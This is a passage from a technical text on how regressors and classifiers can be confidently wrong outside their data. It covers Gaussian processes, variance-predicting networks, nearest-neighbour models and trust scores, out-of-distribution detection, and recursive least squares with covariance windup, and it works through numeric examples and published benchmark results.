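For the five points, one might set m to the average outcome, 6, the prior standard deviation to the spread of the outcomes, 5.9, and ℓ to 1. At x = 10, the nearest training point is six length-scales away and its kernel value is about 0.00000002 of v. The GP therefore predicts 6, with a 95% interval from −6 to 18. This interval is as wide as these settings permit, but the prior gives values near 100 almost no probability.

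| Regressor trained on the five points | Prediction at x = 10 (truth: 100) |
|---|---|
| GP with the settings above | 6 |
| Random forest | At most 16 |
| Straight line | 38 |
| ReLU network that joins the points with straight segments and continues the last one | 58 |

The ranking depends on the example. If y had levelled off at 16 after x = 4, the forest would have been nearly right and the network would have had the largest error.

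### Networks that output their own variance

Some networks return two numbers for each input, a mean μ and a variance σ². Nix and Weigend proposed this design in 1994, and Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, use it as a building block. Apart from a constant, the training loss for one example is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

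The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the variance. If the prediction is off by 3, the loss is 4.5 at σ² = 1, 1.6 at σ² = 9 and 2.3 at σ² = 100. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, 9. Over many similar examples, the network therefore learns their average squared error.

This can go wrong even on familiar inputs. If the predicted mean passes exactly through a training point, the loss falls without limit as the variance approaches zero. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, note that practitioners therefore impose an arbitrary minimum on the variance. A high variance also weakens the training signal for the mean, because the loss divides the error by σ². *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) describes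 how training therefore does little to correct points that the network predicts badly. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) still lists variance overfitting and optimisation among the method's main problems.

The loss is a sum over training points, so it doesn't constrain the variance a network predicts outside their range. Suppose the noise in some data has a standard deviation of 4 at x = 0, 2 at x = 2 and 1 at x = 4. A network that learns the logarithm of the variance can fit these values with a straight downward line. If it continues that line to x = 10, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.125 there, an eighth of the smallest noise level in the data.

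*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) tested a network that predicts a mean and a variance on 500 points from a wavy curve between x = 0 and x = 10, with noise that grew with x. The predicted mean fitted the curve almost perfectly in that range. The predicted variance was much too small there, and it did not increase outside the range, where the mean was wrong.

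Networks that take many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, may behave better. When Kang and colleagues trained networks with this loss on digits and photographs, the variance rose as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. The outputs drifted towards a constant, which here was the mean and variance of all the training outcomes. That is more cautious than a shrinking variance, but for the five points it would give the same 6 ± 12 as the GP.

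One can also impose a variance on inputs far from the data. Detlefsen and colleagues move the learned variance towards a preset value as inputs get farther from the training data. Segonne and colleagues generate artificial inputs just outside the data and train the variance towards a prior there. Both methods require someone to choose the level of variance, and that person cannot use the data to check whether it is high enough.

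### Coverage inside and outside the range

The same failures appear in engineering data. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven public data sets. For five of the data sets, they trained each model on the lower values of a physical variable and tested it on the higher ones. For example, the models had to predict the strength of concrete older than 28 days from younger specimens, or a power plant's output in the hottest quarter of hours from the cooler ones. In the other two data sets, the test conditions included a new engine fault or a new season. For comparison, they tested every model on a random sample from its training conditions, and repeated everything five times with different random splits.

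The table gives averages over all seven data sets for five of the methods. Root-mean-square errors and interval widths are percentages of the outcome's range. "Outside" means above the training range or under the changed conditions.

| Method | Error inside | Error outside | Coverage inside | Coverage outside | Interval width outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 4.4% | 20.9% | 93% | 70% | 56% |
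| Five networks with learned variances, combined | 5.1% | 36.2% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Forest that predicts quantiles | 5.4% | 18.6% | 93% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted trees with conformal intervals | 4.8% | 18.0% | 96% | 48% | 22% |
| Boosted trees that output a mean and a variance | 5.0% | 18.5% | 88% | 40% | 15% |

Outside the range of their data, the three tree methods had the smallest errors but also the lowest coverage, because their intervals widened too little. The conformal method sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out data. It had excellent coverage inside the range, but the held-out data also came from inside the range. On the five data sets that required extrapolation, the 11 methods that always return an interval had an average coverage of only 46%.

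Lawal and colleagues trained models to predict heating needs on simulated buildings with glazing of up to 25%, then tested them on buildings with 40%, which needed 25.4 kWh/m² on average. In one run, two tree methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. The combined networks continued the trend to 24.5. The GP's prediction turned back towards its prior mean, to 21.9, and its interval widened. No tree method's intervals contained more than 4% of the true values. On yacht hulls, whose resistance rises steeply at high speed, the tree methods' intervals contained none of the true values.

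The GP's higher coverage came with very wide intervals. With the common kernel given above, its intervals for a ship's gas turbine contained every true value but were about twice as wide as the entire range of the outcome. Choosing the kernel by its performance on familiar data was not a reliable way to find one that would work outside that data. It reduced coverage to 80% for the turbine but raised it from 8% to 48% on the heating data.

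These averages don't establish a ranking. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent difference between the methods' interval quality outside the range, but with only seven data sets, the comparison had little power to detect one. Three of the data sets came from simulators, and each had only one dividing line between inside and outside the range.

### When the relation itself changes

The quadratic example involved only covariate shift, which a better model could have handled. If the relation between input and outcome changes, a regressor can be confidently wrong even on inputs that appeared many times in its training data.

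Suppose an analyst fits the correct quadratic to the five points. The errors are all zero, so s is zero and the interval has no width. If the relation later becomes y = x² + 20, the model still predicts exactly 4 at x = 2, though the true value is 24. No check on the inputs can detect this, since x = 2 was in the training data.

One of the seven data sets contains a real case, recorded by a low-cost air sensor that stood beside a certified analyser on an Italian road from March 2004 to April 2005. Lawal and colleagues trained models to estimate carbon monoxide from the sensor's readings before December 2004, then tested them on the later months. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range. But winter conditions and the sensor's ageing had changed how its readings related to carbon monoxide levels.

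In one run, monthly coverage from December to March was between 69% and 74% for the GP and between 77% and 84% for the combined networks. Coverage had been at least 93% on held-out hours from before December. The GP did worst, although it had been among the best at extrapolation, because a GP widens its intervals when inputs are far from the training data, and these inputs were not.

Coverage fell less when the relation between inputs and outcome changed than it did under extrapolation. The 11 methods averaged 81% coverage across the air-quality data and the jet-engine data, where the test engines had a fault that was absent from the training data. But a user can detect a changed relation only once someone has measured the true outcome, while a temperature above the training range is visible from the input alone.

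### Holding out the extreme range

A random test set comes from the same range as the training data, so it can't show how a regressor extrapolates. Within that range, it is a good measure of how often the regressor's prediction intervals contain the true value (their coverage), even if the model is wrong. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, leaving out each point in turn accurately estimates a linear regression's coverage in large samples, whether or not the true relation is linear. The result applies only to new inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

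To test extrapolation, one can hold out the extreme range of an input:

1. Choose the input most likely to leave its range in use, such as temperature, age or speed.
2. Set aside the rows with the highest values, for example the top quarter, or the lowest if use will move that way.
3. Set aside a random sample of the remaining rows and train on the rest.
4. Compare error, interval coverage and average interval width on the two held-out sets.

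To apply the test to the thousand points from y = x², the analyst fits a line to those below x = 3. The line's 95% intervals contain about 96% of a random sample of points from below 3, but none of the points between 3 and 4. The analyst can therefore see that the intervals fail outside the range of the fitted data without needing an observation at x = 10.

Reporting coverage separately by distance from the training range also helps. When Lawal and colleagues made high values more common in the test data but left some in the training data, the combined networks' coverage averaged 91% but was only 81% in the worst subgroup. All the rows from one engine belong on the same side of the split, as with brain scans from the same patient.

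*Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), a paper on finding formulas that hold beyond their data, uses the interval score to judge coverage and width together. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, and lower is better. At x = 10, the straight line's interval is 38 wide and misses the true value by 43, so it scores about 1,760. An interval from 0 to 200 would contain the true value and score 200.

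A model that predicts the held-out extreme points well may still fail further out. The function that reaches 130 at x = 10 is almost identical to x² up to x = 4, so holding out the points between 3 and 4 could not distinguish them. If testers use the extreme range to choose between models, they need a second, more extreme range for the final check.

Holding out the latest period instead of the highest values can show whether the relation between inputs and target has changed, but only if the change has already happened. In the air-quality data, the change came with winter, so a test on the last weeks of autumn would have given no warning. Only continued comparison with the certified analyser, even for a few hours a month, could have shown that the errors had grown.

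## Testing nearest-neighbour models

A nearest-neighbour model compares each new input with stored examples and has no fitted line or curve to extend beyond its data. Its confident errors therefore depend on which examples count as close and how the model combines them. The basic method either takes a vote among the *k* closest examples, using the winning class's share as the confidence, or averages their outcomes. It uses distances, usually straight-line (Euclidean), only to select those examples.

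In the six-point data set, class A has points at 1, 2 and 3, and class B has points at 7, 8 and 9. With k = 3, the model gives these outputs:

| Query | Nearest examples | Distance to the nearest | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5.1 | 7, 3, 8 | 1.9 | B, 67% |
| x = 8.5 | 8, 9, 7 | 0.5 | B, 100% |
| x = 100 | 9, 8, 7 | 91 | B, 100% |

Every training point is 1 unit from another, while the query at x = 100 is 91 units from the nearest one. Yet the model is as confident at x = 100 as at x = 8.5, in the middle of class B, and more confident than at x = 5.1, between the two classes.

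A common variant weights each vote by one divided by the distance. This changes nothing at x = 100, because all three votes are for B. If all six points vote, B's weighted share falls from 91% at x = 8.5 to 52% at x = 100. This fall is not a reliable warning, because far from the data all the weights are nearly equal and the vote only reproduces the class shares in the training data. If the training data had nine times as many B's as A's, B would get about 90% at any distant point.

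### Wrong labels and misleading features

With k = 1, the predicted label's share of the vote is always 100%. If someone mislabels the point at x = 2 as B, the model returns B with 100% confidence for every query between 1.5 and 2.5. With k = 3, it returns A with 67% confidence, because the correct labels at 1 and 3 outvote the wrong one.

A larger *k* reduces the influence of wrong labels but can also prevent the model from ever predicting a rare class. With two classes and *k* = 5, a class with only two stored examples can never win the vote, even when the query is identical to one of them. Duplicates are also a problem, because five copies of one record give a nearby query a unanimous vote based on a single observation.

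The units of the features can also determine the prediction. Suppose a loan applicant earns $40,000 and has missed six payments. One stored customer earned $40,100, missed no payments and repaid the loan. Another earned $41,000, missed six payments and defaulted. With income in dollars, the distances to these customers are about 100 and 1,000, so the nearest neighbour is the one who repaid. With income in thousands of dollars, the distances are about 6 and 1, so the nearest neighbour is the one who defaulted. A model with k = 1 would make either prediction with 100% confidence.

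Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but it also gives an irrelevant feature, such as customer number, as much influence as a relevant one. To test for this, one can shuffle one feature's values among the rows and count how many confident labels change. If shuffling the customer numbers changes many of them, the model is choosing neighbours by customer number.

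### Distances that become nearly equal

Irrelevant features do more damage as their number grows, because their random differences add up until every stored example is about equally far away. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, prove a theorem about when this happens. Let m be the number of features, or dimensions, and d the distance between a random query and a random stored example. The condition is that, for some fixed p > 0,

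var(dᵖ) / (E[dᵖ])² → 0 as m → ∞

Then, for every ε > 0, the probability that the farthest example is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest tends to 1. The theorem assumes a fixed number of stored examples, drawn independently of each other and of the query.

Under this condition, dᵖ divided by its average approaches 1 for each stored example. Since the number of examples is fixed, this also holds for the nearest and farthest examples, so the ratio of their distances approaches 1.

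Independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1 meet the condition. With p = 2, the quantity above is 1.4/m, so it falls from 1.4 with one feature to 0.014 with 100. If all the features are copies of a single one, it stays at 1.4 however many there are, because the data still lie on a line. But correlation alone does not prevent the effect. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every feature correlates with every other and the condition still holds. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, prove the converse of the theorem to establish when nearest neighbours stay meaningful in any number of dimensions.

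The theorem does not give the rate at which the effect grows as dimensions are added, so Beyer and colleagues simulated it with a million evenly spread points. In one dimension, the farthest point was around ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. In ten dimensions it was about ten times as far, and in 20 dimensions four times. They also examined about 13,500 real images, each described by 64 numbers. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images were no more than three times as far away as the nearest one.

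When distances are this similar, a small measurement error can change which examples are nearest. The vote can still be meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one. If the query falls outside every cluster, the theorem applies to the choice of cluster, which becomes nearly arbitrary. All *k* neighbours may still come from the same cluster and share a class, so an unfamiliar input can get a unanimous vote. Beyer and colleagues advise comparing the nearest distance with the average distance before relying on a nearest-neighbour search.

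### A few neighbours for everyone

Some points in high-dimensional data are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) calls these points hubs. For each point *x*, the paper counts Nₖ(*x*), the number of other points that have *x* among their *k* nearest neighbours. The average count is always *k*, but the spread depends on the data.

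One experiment used 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. In three dimensions, the counts had a skewness of 0.12, where 0 means no skew and a large positive value means a long upper tail. Skewness rose to 2.1 in 20 dimensions and 19.2 in 100 dimensions, where some points were neighbours of several hundred others. A wrong label on one of these hubs enters hundreds of votes, compared with about five for an ordinary point.

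Radovanović and colleagues draw on a theorem that Newman and Rinott proved in 1985 for k = 1 to describe when hubs appear. The theorem assumes that the features are independent and have the same distribution, and that the distance is a sum of one term g per feature, such as the squared difference, with finite, non-zero variance. Let X, Y and Z be independent values of one feature, and let β be the correlation between g(X, Y) and g(X, Z).

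- If β > 0, then as first the number of dimensions and then the number of points tend to infinity, the probability that a given point is anyone's nearest neighbour tends to 0, while the variance of N₁ grows without limit. A few points are then the nearest neighbours of nearly all the others.
- If β = 0, N₁ tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and there are no hubs.

β is positive when the data have a centre, because a value near the middle is close to most other values. With squared differences, it is 1/7 for evenly spread data and 1/4 for normal data. It is zero for points spread evenly around a circle, where no position is more central than another. The order of the limits matters too. If the number of points grows first, so that data are plentiful relative to the dimensions, hubs do not appear.

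Real features are rarely independent, so Radovanović and colleagues also examined 50 real data sets. The skewness of the counts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively occupy. Hubs mostly lay near the centres of clusters. Anyone who maintains a nearest-neighbour model can compute Nₖ for every stored example and check the labels of those with the highest counts first.

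### Averages that cannot follow a trend

A nearest-neighbour regressor returns an average of stored outcomes, so, like a random forest, it cannot predict a value above the highest of them or below the lowest. This prevents absurd outputs such as a negative rent, which a straight line can produce if extended far enough, but it also means the regressor cannot follow a trend beyond that range.

Suppose a flat's monthly rent rises by $50 a year, from $1,050 in year 1 to $1,500 in year 10, and the model uses the three nearest years.

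| Year | Rents of the three nearest years | Prediction | True rent | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,200, $1,250, $1,300 | $1,250 | $1,250 | $0 |
| 11 | $1,400, $1,450, $1,500 | $1,450 | $1,550 | $100 |
| 20 | $1,400, $1,450, $1,500 | $1,450 | $2,000 | $550 |

The three rents differ by at most $100 in every row. A user who took that spread as a measure of confidence would trust the prediction for year 20 as much as the one for year 5. Holding out the most recent years reveals the error.

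### Distance limits and the trust score

The model already computes the distances, so it can use them as evidence with little extra computation. The simplest way is to withhold an answer when the nearest example, or the *k*-th nearest, is too far away. With a limit of 2 on the nearest distance, the six-point model answers at 5.1 and 8.5 and abstains at 100. A practical way to set the limit is to measure the distances for held-out familiar inputs and choose a value that 95% of them fall below. This requires no unfamiliar examples, but the model then withholds its answer for about one familiar input in 20. It also withholds correct extrapolations, such as "flooded" for a river that has risen 100 metres.

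A fixed distance limit can also replace *k*, so that every example within it votes. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not occur under this definition of a neighbour. Some queries then have no neighbours, so the model must abstain on them.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distances to check the labels of any classifier, including a neural network. Their method first removes each class's most isolated examples, which may be outliers. It then computes

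trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. With all six data points kept, the score for label B is 5.5/0.5 = 11 at x = 8.5, 2.1/1.9 = 1.1 at x = 5.1, and 97/91 = 1.07 at x = 100. The low score at x = 100 is a warning that the vote did not provide. But the score also depends on how far apart the classes are. If class A lay around x = −1,000, the scores would be about 2,000 at x = 8.5 and 12 at x = 100, so a cut-off that works for one data set can fail on another.

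Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for large samples. It assumes that each class lies mostly on or near a smooth, low-dimensional surface, and that a point is more likely to belong to class i than class j whenever its distance to i's dense region is less than 1 − γ times its distance to j's. Apart from an estimation error that shrinks with more data, a score below 1 − γ then means that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a score above 1/(1 − γ) means that it agrees. For γ = 0.2, the cut-offs are 0.8 and 1.25.

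Even the best possible classifier makes errors where classes overlap, so agreement with it does not guarantee a correct label. The second assumption is also strong for unfamiliar inputs, because it requires closeness to indicate the class everywhere. It does not prevent an error when the input is a fox and the only classes are cats and dogs.

In experiments on five small data sets, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifiers became more accurate. On three sets of digits and small photographs, the score brought little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a later method that combines the similarity of the neighbours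 in each class with the classifier's own output.

### Neighbours inside a neural network

The distance between two pictures' raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar their contents are, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. Researchers therefore often measure the distance between representations, the lists of numbers that a network's layers compute from an input.

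Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search for neighbours at every layer. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the input through the network and record its representation at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the 75 training examples with the most similar representations.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for held-out familiar examples and their correct labels. The share of those examples with a count at least as high is the label's score.
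5. Return the label with the highest score, and report that score as the credibility.

For example, suppose 60 of an input's neighbours have a different label from the one being tested. If 45 of 750 held-out examples have at least 60 neighbours whose labels differ from their own, the tested label's score is 6%. The method is a form of conformal prediction. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, no more than about 5% of them should have a credibility of 5% or less.

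A network trained on handwritten digits gave letters an average softmax confidence of 33%, while their average credibility was 6%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the averages were 31% and 9%. A network trained on house numbers had an average confidence of 52% on photographs of animals and vehicles, while the average credibility was 15%. Accuracy on familiar inputs hardly changed. Papernot and McDaniel also found several mislabelled digits by looking for test images with high credibility for a label other than the recorded one.

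Credibility depends on the neighbours' labels, not their distance from the input. An input far from all the training data has full credibility if its neighbours at every layer have the same label, as the three B's do at x = 100. The method works when an unfamiliar input has neighbours from different classes, which is common but not guaranteed.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) take the representation from the network's second-to-last layer, scale it to length 1, and measure its distance to the *k*-th nearest training example. The detector rejects an input if this distance exceeds a limit that 95% of familiar inputs stay below. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar for networks trained on ImageNet. Contrastive training, used in the last column, pulls images of the same class together in the representation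 and pushes other classes away.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Neighbour distance | Neighbour distance, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (nature) | 55% | 60% | 30% |
| SUN (scenes) | 71% | 69% | 49% |
| Places (scenes) | 74% | 78% | 59% |
| Textures | 68% | 11% | 16% |
| Average | 67% | 55% | 38% |

With ordinary training, the whole advantage of neighbour distance over softmax confidence came from the texture images. On the other three sets, neighbour distance accepted an average of 69% of the images and softmax confidence accepted 67%. Contrastive training brought a much broader improvement. *ClusterMine* reports that Places overlaps with ImageNet, so some of the accepted Places images may not be errors.

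New classes that resemble known ones were harder to reject. With a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, 11% of images from five fairly dissimilar sets were wrongly accepted as familiar, compared with 39% of images from the more similar CIFAR-100. These results are from 2022, but *BootOOD* noted in 2025 that many newer detectors still struggle with classes that resemble known ones.

### Unfamiliar inputs that land among familiar ones

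Sun and colleagues prove that their rule matches an ideal detector based on estimated densities. They assume that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in the representation outside the dense region of familiar ones. This may not hold for a trained network, because it is trained to separate the known classes and can discard everything else, including the features that would distinguish a fox from a dog.

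The six points show how this can happen. If the learned representation is the output of the earlier logistic model with slope 1 and midpoint 5, it maps x = 8 to 0.953, x = 9 to 0.982 and x = 100 to almost exactly 1. The query at 100 is then 0.018 from its nearest neighbour, while no two training points are closer than 0.029, so by this measure the query looks more familiar than any training point.

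Scaling every representation to length 1 can also hide unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example of a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 raised the softmax confidence to nearly 100%. Scaling the representation to length 1 cancels the multiplication, so the detector measures the same distance as before. But when Sun and colleagues left out the scaling, about 99% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar in their ImageNet test. Familiar images tend to have longer representations, which can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions.

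An extreme form of the problem can occur in networks that learn from a single class. Salehi and colleagues describe Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place normal examples close to a central point. The network can do this perfectly by sending every input to that point, and after very long training it does. All distances are then zero, so no distance limit can separate normal inputs from abnormal ones.

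An input's nearest neighbours can help explain why a model gave it a particular label. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet classifier labelled "basketball". The ten nearest training images of that class, measured at the last hidden layer, showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed tennis players on grass. They suspect that the ball's appearance and position contributed to the first label, but they do not rule out an effect of skin colour, which earlier researchers had suggested.

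Testers can measure how often such cases pass a distance check by collecting examples of new classes and counting those that fall within the limit and receive a unanimous vote. They should measure distance in the same representation that the deployed model uses, since an input far away in raw features may be close in that representation. For tabular data, a second limit on the raw features makes sense, because it would reject x = 100 even though the logistic model maps it close to x = 9.

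## Testing recursive least-squares estimators

Recursive least squares (RLS) discards each observation after using it and keeps only the coefficients and their covariance matrix, P, so a tester can't look up the examples behind a prediction as they could with a nearest-neighbour model. P can be small even when the coefficients are badly wrong. This happens mostly when the true relation changes after P has shrunk, or when the inputs never varied in a way that would have exposed the error.

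### The recursion

Let x be the list of inputs at one step, y the outcome and θ the list of coefficients. The prediction xᵀθ is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient. Every new observation leads to four calculations:

1. Prediction error: e = y − xᵀθ_old
2. Gain: K = P_old x / (λ + xᵀP_old x)
3. Estimate: θ_new = θ_old + K e
4. Covariance: P_new = (P_old − K xᵀP_old) / λ

The gain K determines how far each coefficient moves in response to the error. An observation made m steps ago has weight λᵐ, where the forgetting factor λ is at most 1. With λ = 1, all observations count equally. *Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation* (2026), which applies this recursion to electricity grids, gives the memory length as −1/ln λ observations. An observation's weight falls to 37% at that age, which is about 50 steps for λ = 0.98.

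The fourth calculation is equivalent to P_new⁻¹ = λP_old⁻¹ + xxᵀ, where xxᵀ is the table of pairwise products of the inputs. For a single coefficient and λ = 1, this is the update for P given earlier.

If the noise has standard deviation σ, the standard error of coefficient i is σ√Pᵢᵢ, where Pᵢᵢ is the coefficient's entry on the diagonal of P. The standard error of a prediction is σ√(xᵀPx), or σ√(1 + xᵀPx) including the noise in the new outcome. These formulas assume that the relation is linear, its coefficients stay constant and the inputs contain no measurement error. They also assume that the noise is independent from step to step, with a mean of zero and a known, constant variance. The starting value of P matters too, because σ² times that value represents how far the true coefficients are likely to be from the starting guess.

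Forgetting changes what P means. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020) shows that RLS with λ below 1 gives the most probable coefficients if the noise is normal and was larger in older observations. At λ = 0.98, the method treats an observation from 100 steps ago as if its noise variance were 7.5 times the current one. If the noise variance has been constant and RLS is estimating a constant, P eventually overstates the variance of the estimate by a factor of almost 2. This makes P cautious, but only while the coefficients stay the same.

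### An estimate that goes stale

Suppose a sensor measures a constant directly, so x is always 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The constant is 1 for the first 1,000 observations and 2 for the next 100. With λ = 1 and a large starting P, the estimate is simply the average:

(1,000 · 1 + 100 · 2) / 1,100 = 1.09

P is 1/1,100, so the reported standard error is 0.1/√1,100 = 0.003. The estimate is 0.91 too low, or about 300 standard errors. By the time of the change, the gain had fallen to about 0.001, so each new observation moved the estimate by only about a thousandth of the prediction error. Lai and Bernstein (2023) call this sluggish adaptation in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* and attribute it to the steady shrinking of P.

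A user who doesn't know σ might estimate it from all 1,100 prediction errors. The large errors after the change would raise the estimate of σ from 0.1 to about 0.3 and the reported standard error to 0.009. The parameter estimate would still be off by about 100 standard errors.

A lower λ speeds up recovery. The table shows the expected results after the same 1,100 observations, with σ known.

| λ | Estimate (truth: 2) | Reported standard error | Error in standard errors |
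|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.003 | 300 |
| 0.999 | 1.14 | 0.004 | 220 |
| 0.99 | 1.63 | 0.010 | 37 |
| 0.98 | 1.87 | 0.014 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 1.99 | 0.022 | 0.3 |

At λ = 0.98 the estimate looks much better but is still a confident error, since the truth lies nine standard errors away. At λ = 0.95 the estimate has recovered, but before the change, noise makes it fluctuate about five times as much as at λ = 1. Goel and colleagues note that practitioners usually find λ by trial and error, typically between 0.99 and 0.9999, and that performance is often extremely sensitive to the choice. Most values in that range would leave this estimate dozens or hundreds of standard errors from the truth.

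### Inputs that all point the same way

RLS can also be confidently wrong when nothing has changed. Suppose a model has two inputs with true weights (3, 1), the starting guess for the weights is (0, 0), and the input values are always (1, 1) or a multiple of it. At (1, 1) the outcome is 3 + 1 = 4, apart from noise, so the data determine the sum of the weights but not the individual weights. If P starts with the same number p along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, every update moves both weights equally, and they approach (2, 2).

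These weights give the right prediction for every input along (1, 1). At (1, −1), they predict 2 − 2 = 0, but the true value is 3 − 1 = 2. The prediction there depends only on the starting guess. If the weights started at (5, 0), they would approach (4.5, −0.5) and predict 5 at (1, −1).

In the direction of (1, −1), P keeps its starting value p, since no observation carries any information about that direction. The standard error of the prediction at (1, −1) is σ√(2p). With σ = 0.1, the results are:

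| Starting value p | Standard error at (1, −1) | Error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 141 |

P therefore shows the ignorance only if its starting value was large. With σ = 0.1, a starting value of 1 means that the user expects each weight to lie within about 0.2 of the starting guess, so it is not the neutral default it may appear to be.

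Testers cannot rely on the prediction errors to detect wrong weights either. Goel and colleagues prove that, with constant weights and no noise, the prediction errors tend to zero whether or not the inputs are sufficient to determine the weights. In one of their examples, two different input signals led to two different sets of estimated weights, both wrong, and the prediction errors went to zero in both cases.

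The condition that rules this out is persistent excitation. A sequence of inputs is persistently exciting if there are a window length and two positive numbers α and β such that, in every window of that length,

αI ≤ Σ xxᵀ ≤ βI

Here I is the identity matrix. The left-hand side requires the inputs to vary by a minimum amount in every direction within every window, so varied inputs at the start are not enough. Inputs that alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet the condition, but a constant input of (1, 1) does not. Goel and colleagues explain that a single sine wave can determine only two parameters. When they fed three sine waves into a model with ten coefficients, the inputs carried information in only six directions. Similarly, a speakerphone that plays one steady tone gets very little information about how the room carries speech.

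With λ = 1, P can shrink towards zero without persistent excitation, because information accumulates even if it arrives more and more slowly. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) links the reduction of P directly to accumulated Fisher information, a measure of how much information the data contain about the coefficients. With λ below 1, old information decays, so the inputs must keep providing new information.

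### Covariance windup

| Inputs | P with λ = 1 | P with λ below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistently exciting | Tends to zero | Stays within fixed limits |
| Not persistently exciting | Stays bounded, and may never shrink in some directions | Grows without limit in some directions |

The bottom-right cell describes covariance windup. Along any direction the inputs never use, each step divides P by λ and adds no information. At λ = 0.98, P grows in that direction by a factor of 1/0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 24,000, over 500 steps. If p was 1 in the (1, 1) example, the standard error at (1, −1) rises from 0.14 to 22.

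A standard error of 22 is a warning rather than a confident error. But it also makes the gain very large in the unused direction, so a little new information can move the weights a long way. Suppose the next input after these 500 steps is (1.01, 0.99). The weights (2, 2) predict 4.00, and the true value is 4.02. Without noise, the update moves the weights to about (2.8, 1.2), close to the true weights. With noise of +0.1, which is quite ordinary here, it moves them to about (7, −3), and the prediction at (1, −1) jumps from 0 to 10, with a standard error of about 9.

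Such jumps matter most when a controller acts on the estimates, because a bad estimate then changes the machine's behaviour. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, shows that several widely used estimation algorithms can produce sudden bursts that later die down, and links these bursts to poor regulation. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) derives a lower bound on how badly a wide class of such algorithms can perform when there are disturbances and the inputs carry too little information, so a better formula within that class can't remove the problem entirely.

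### Correlated noise, noisy inputs and rounding errors

P also understates the uncertainty when the noise is correlated. Suppose each noise value has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, as can happen when a sensor's temperature drifts. The variance of an average over many observations is then about 19 times the value from the formula for independent noise. After 1,000 measurements of a constant, RLS with λ = 1 gives a standard error of 0.003, but the true standard error is about 0.014. A 95% interval therefore contains the true value only about 35% of the time.

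Noise in the inputs shifts the estimate itself. If the true coefficient is 2, the real inputs have a variance of 1, and the sensor adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25, RLS approaches

2 · 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6

More data narrows the interval around 1.6, much as it did for the straight line fitted to a curve. After 10,000 observations, with σ estimated from the prediction errors, the standard error is 0.008 and the estimate is 50 standard errors too low. The estimate may still be good enough for prediction, since 1.6 gives the best linear predictions from inputs measured with the same faulty sensor, but it is wrong for anyone who needs the coefficient itself or later installs a better sensor. According to Goel and colleagues, keeping RLS estimates correct under such noise is an open problem. Lai and Bernstein's 2023 paper gives a bound on the bias that requires persistent excitation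 and known limits on the noise.

Rounding can corrupt P even if every assumption holds. Computers usually store about 16 significant digits, and at λ = 0.98 windup multiplies P by 10¹⁶ in about 1,800 steps. The calculation then mixes very large and very small numbers, and rounding can wipe out the small ones. Goel and colleagues found that, with λ = 0.999, the estimates for the model with three sine waves and ten coefficients eventually diverged for this reason, even though the simulated data contained no noise. *OLR-WAA* (2025), a paper on regression with streaming data, still lists numerical instability as a drawback of RLS. One defence is to store and update a square root of P, which keeps the computed variances from becoming negative.

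### Divergence of the Kalman filter

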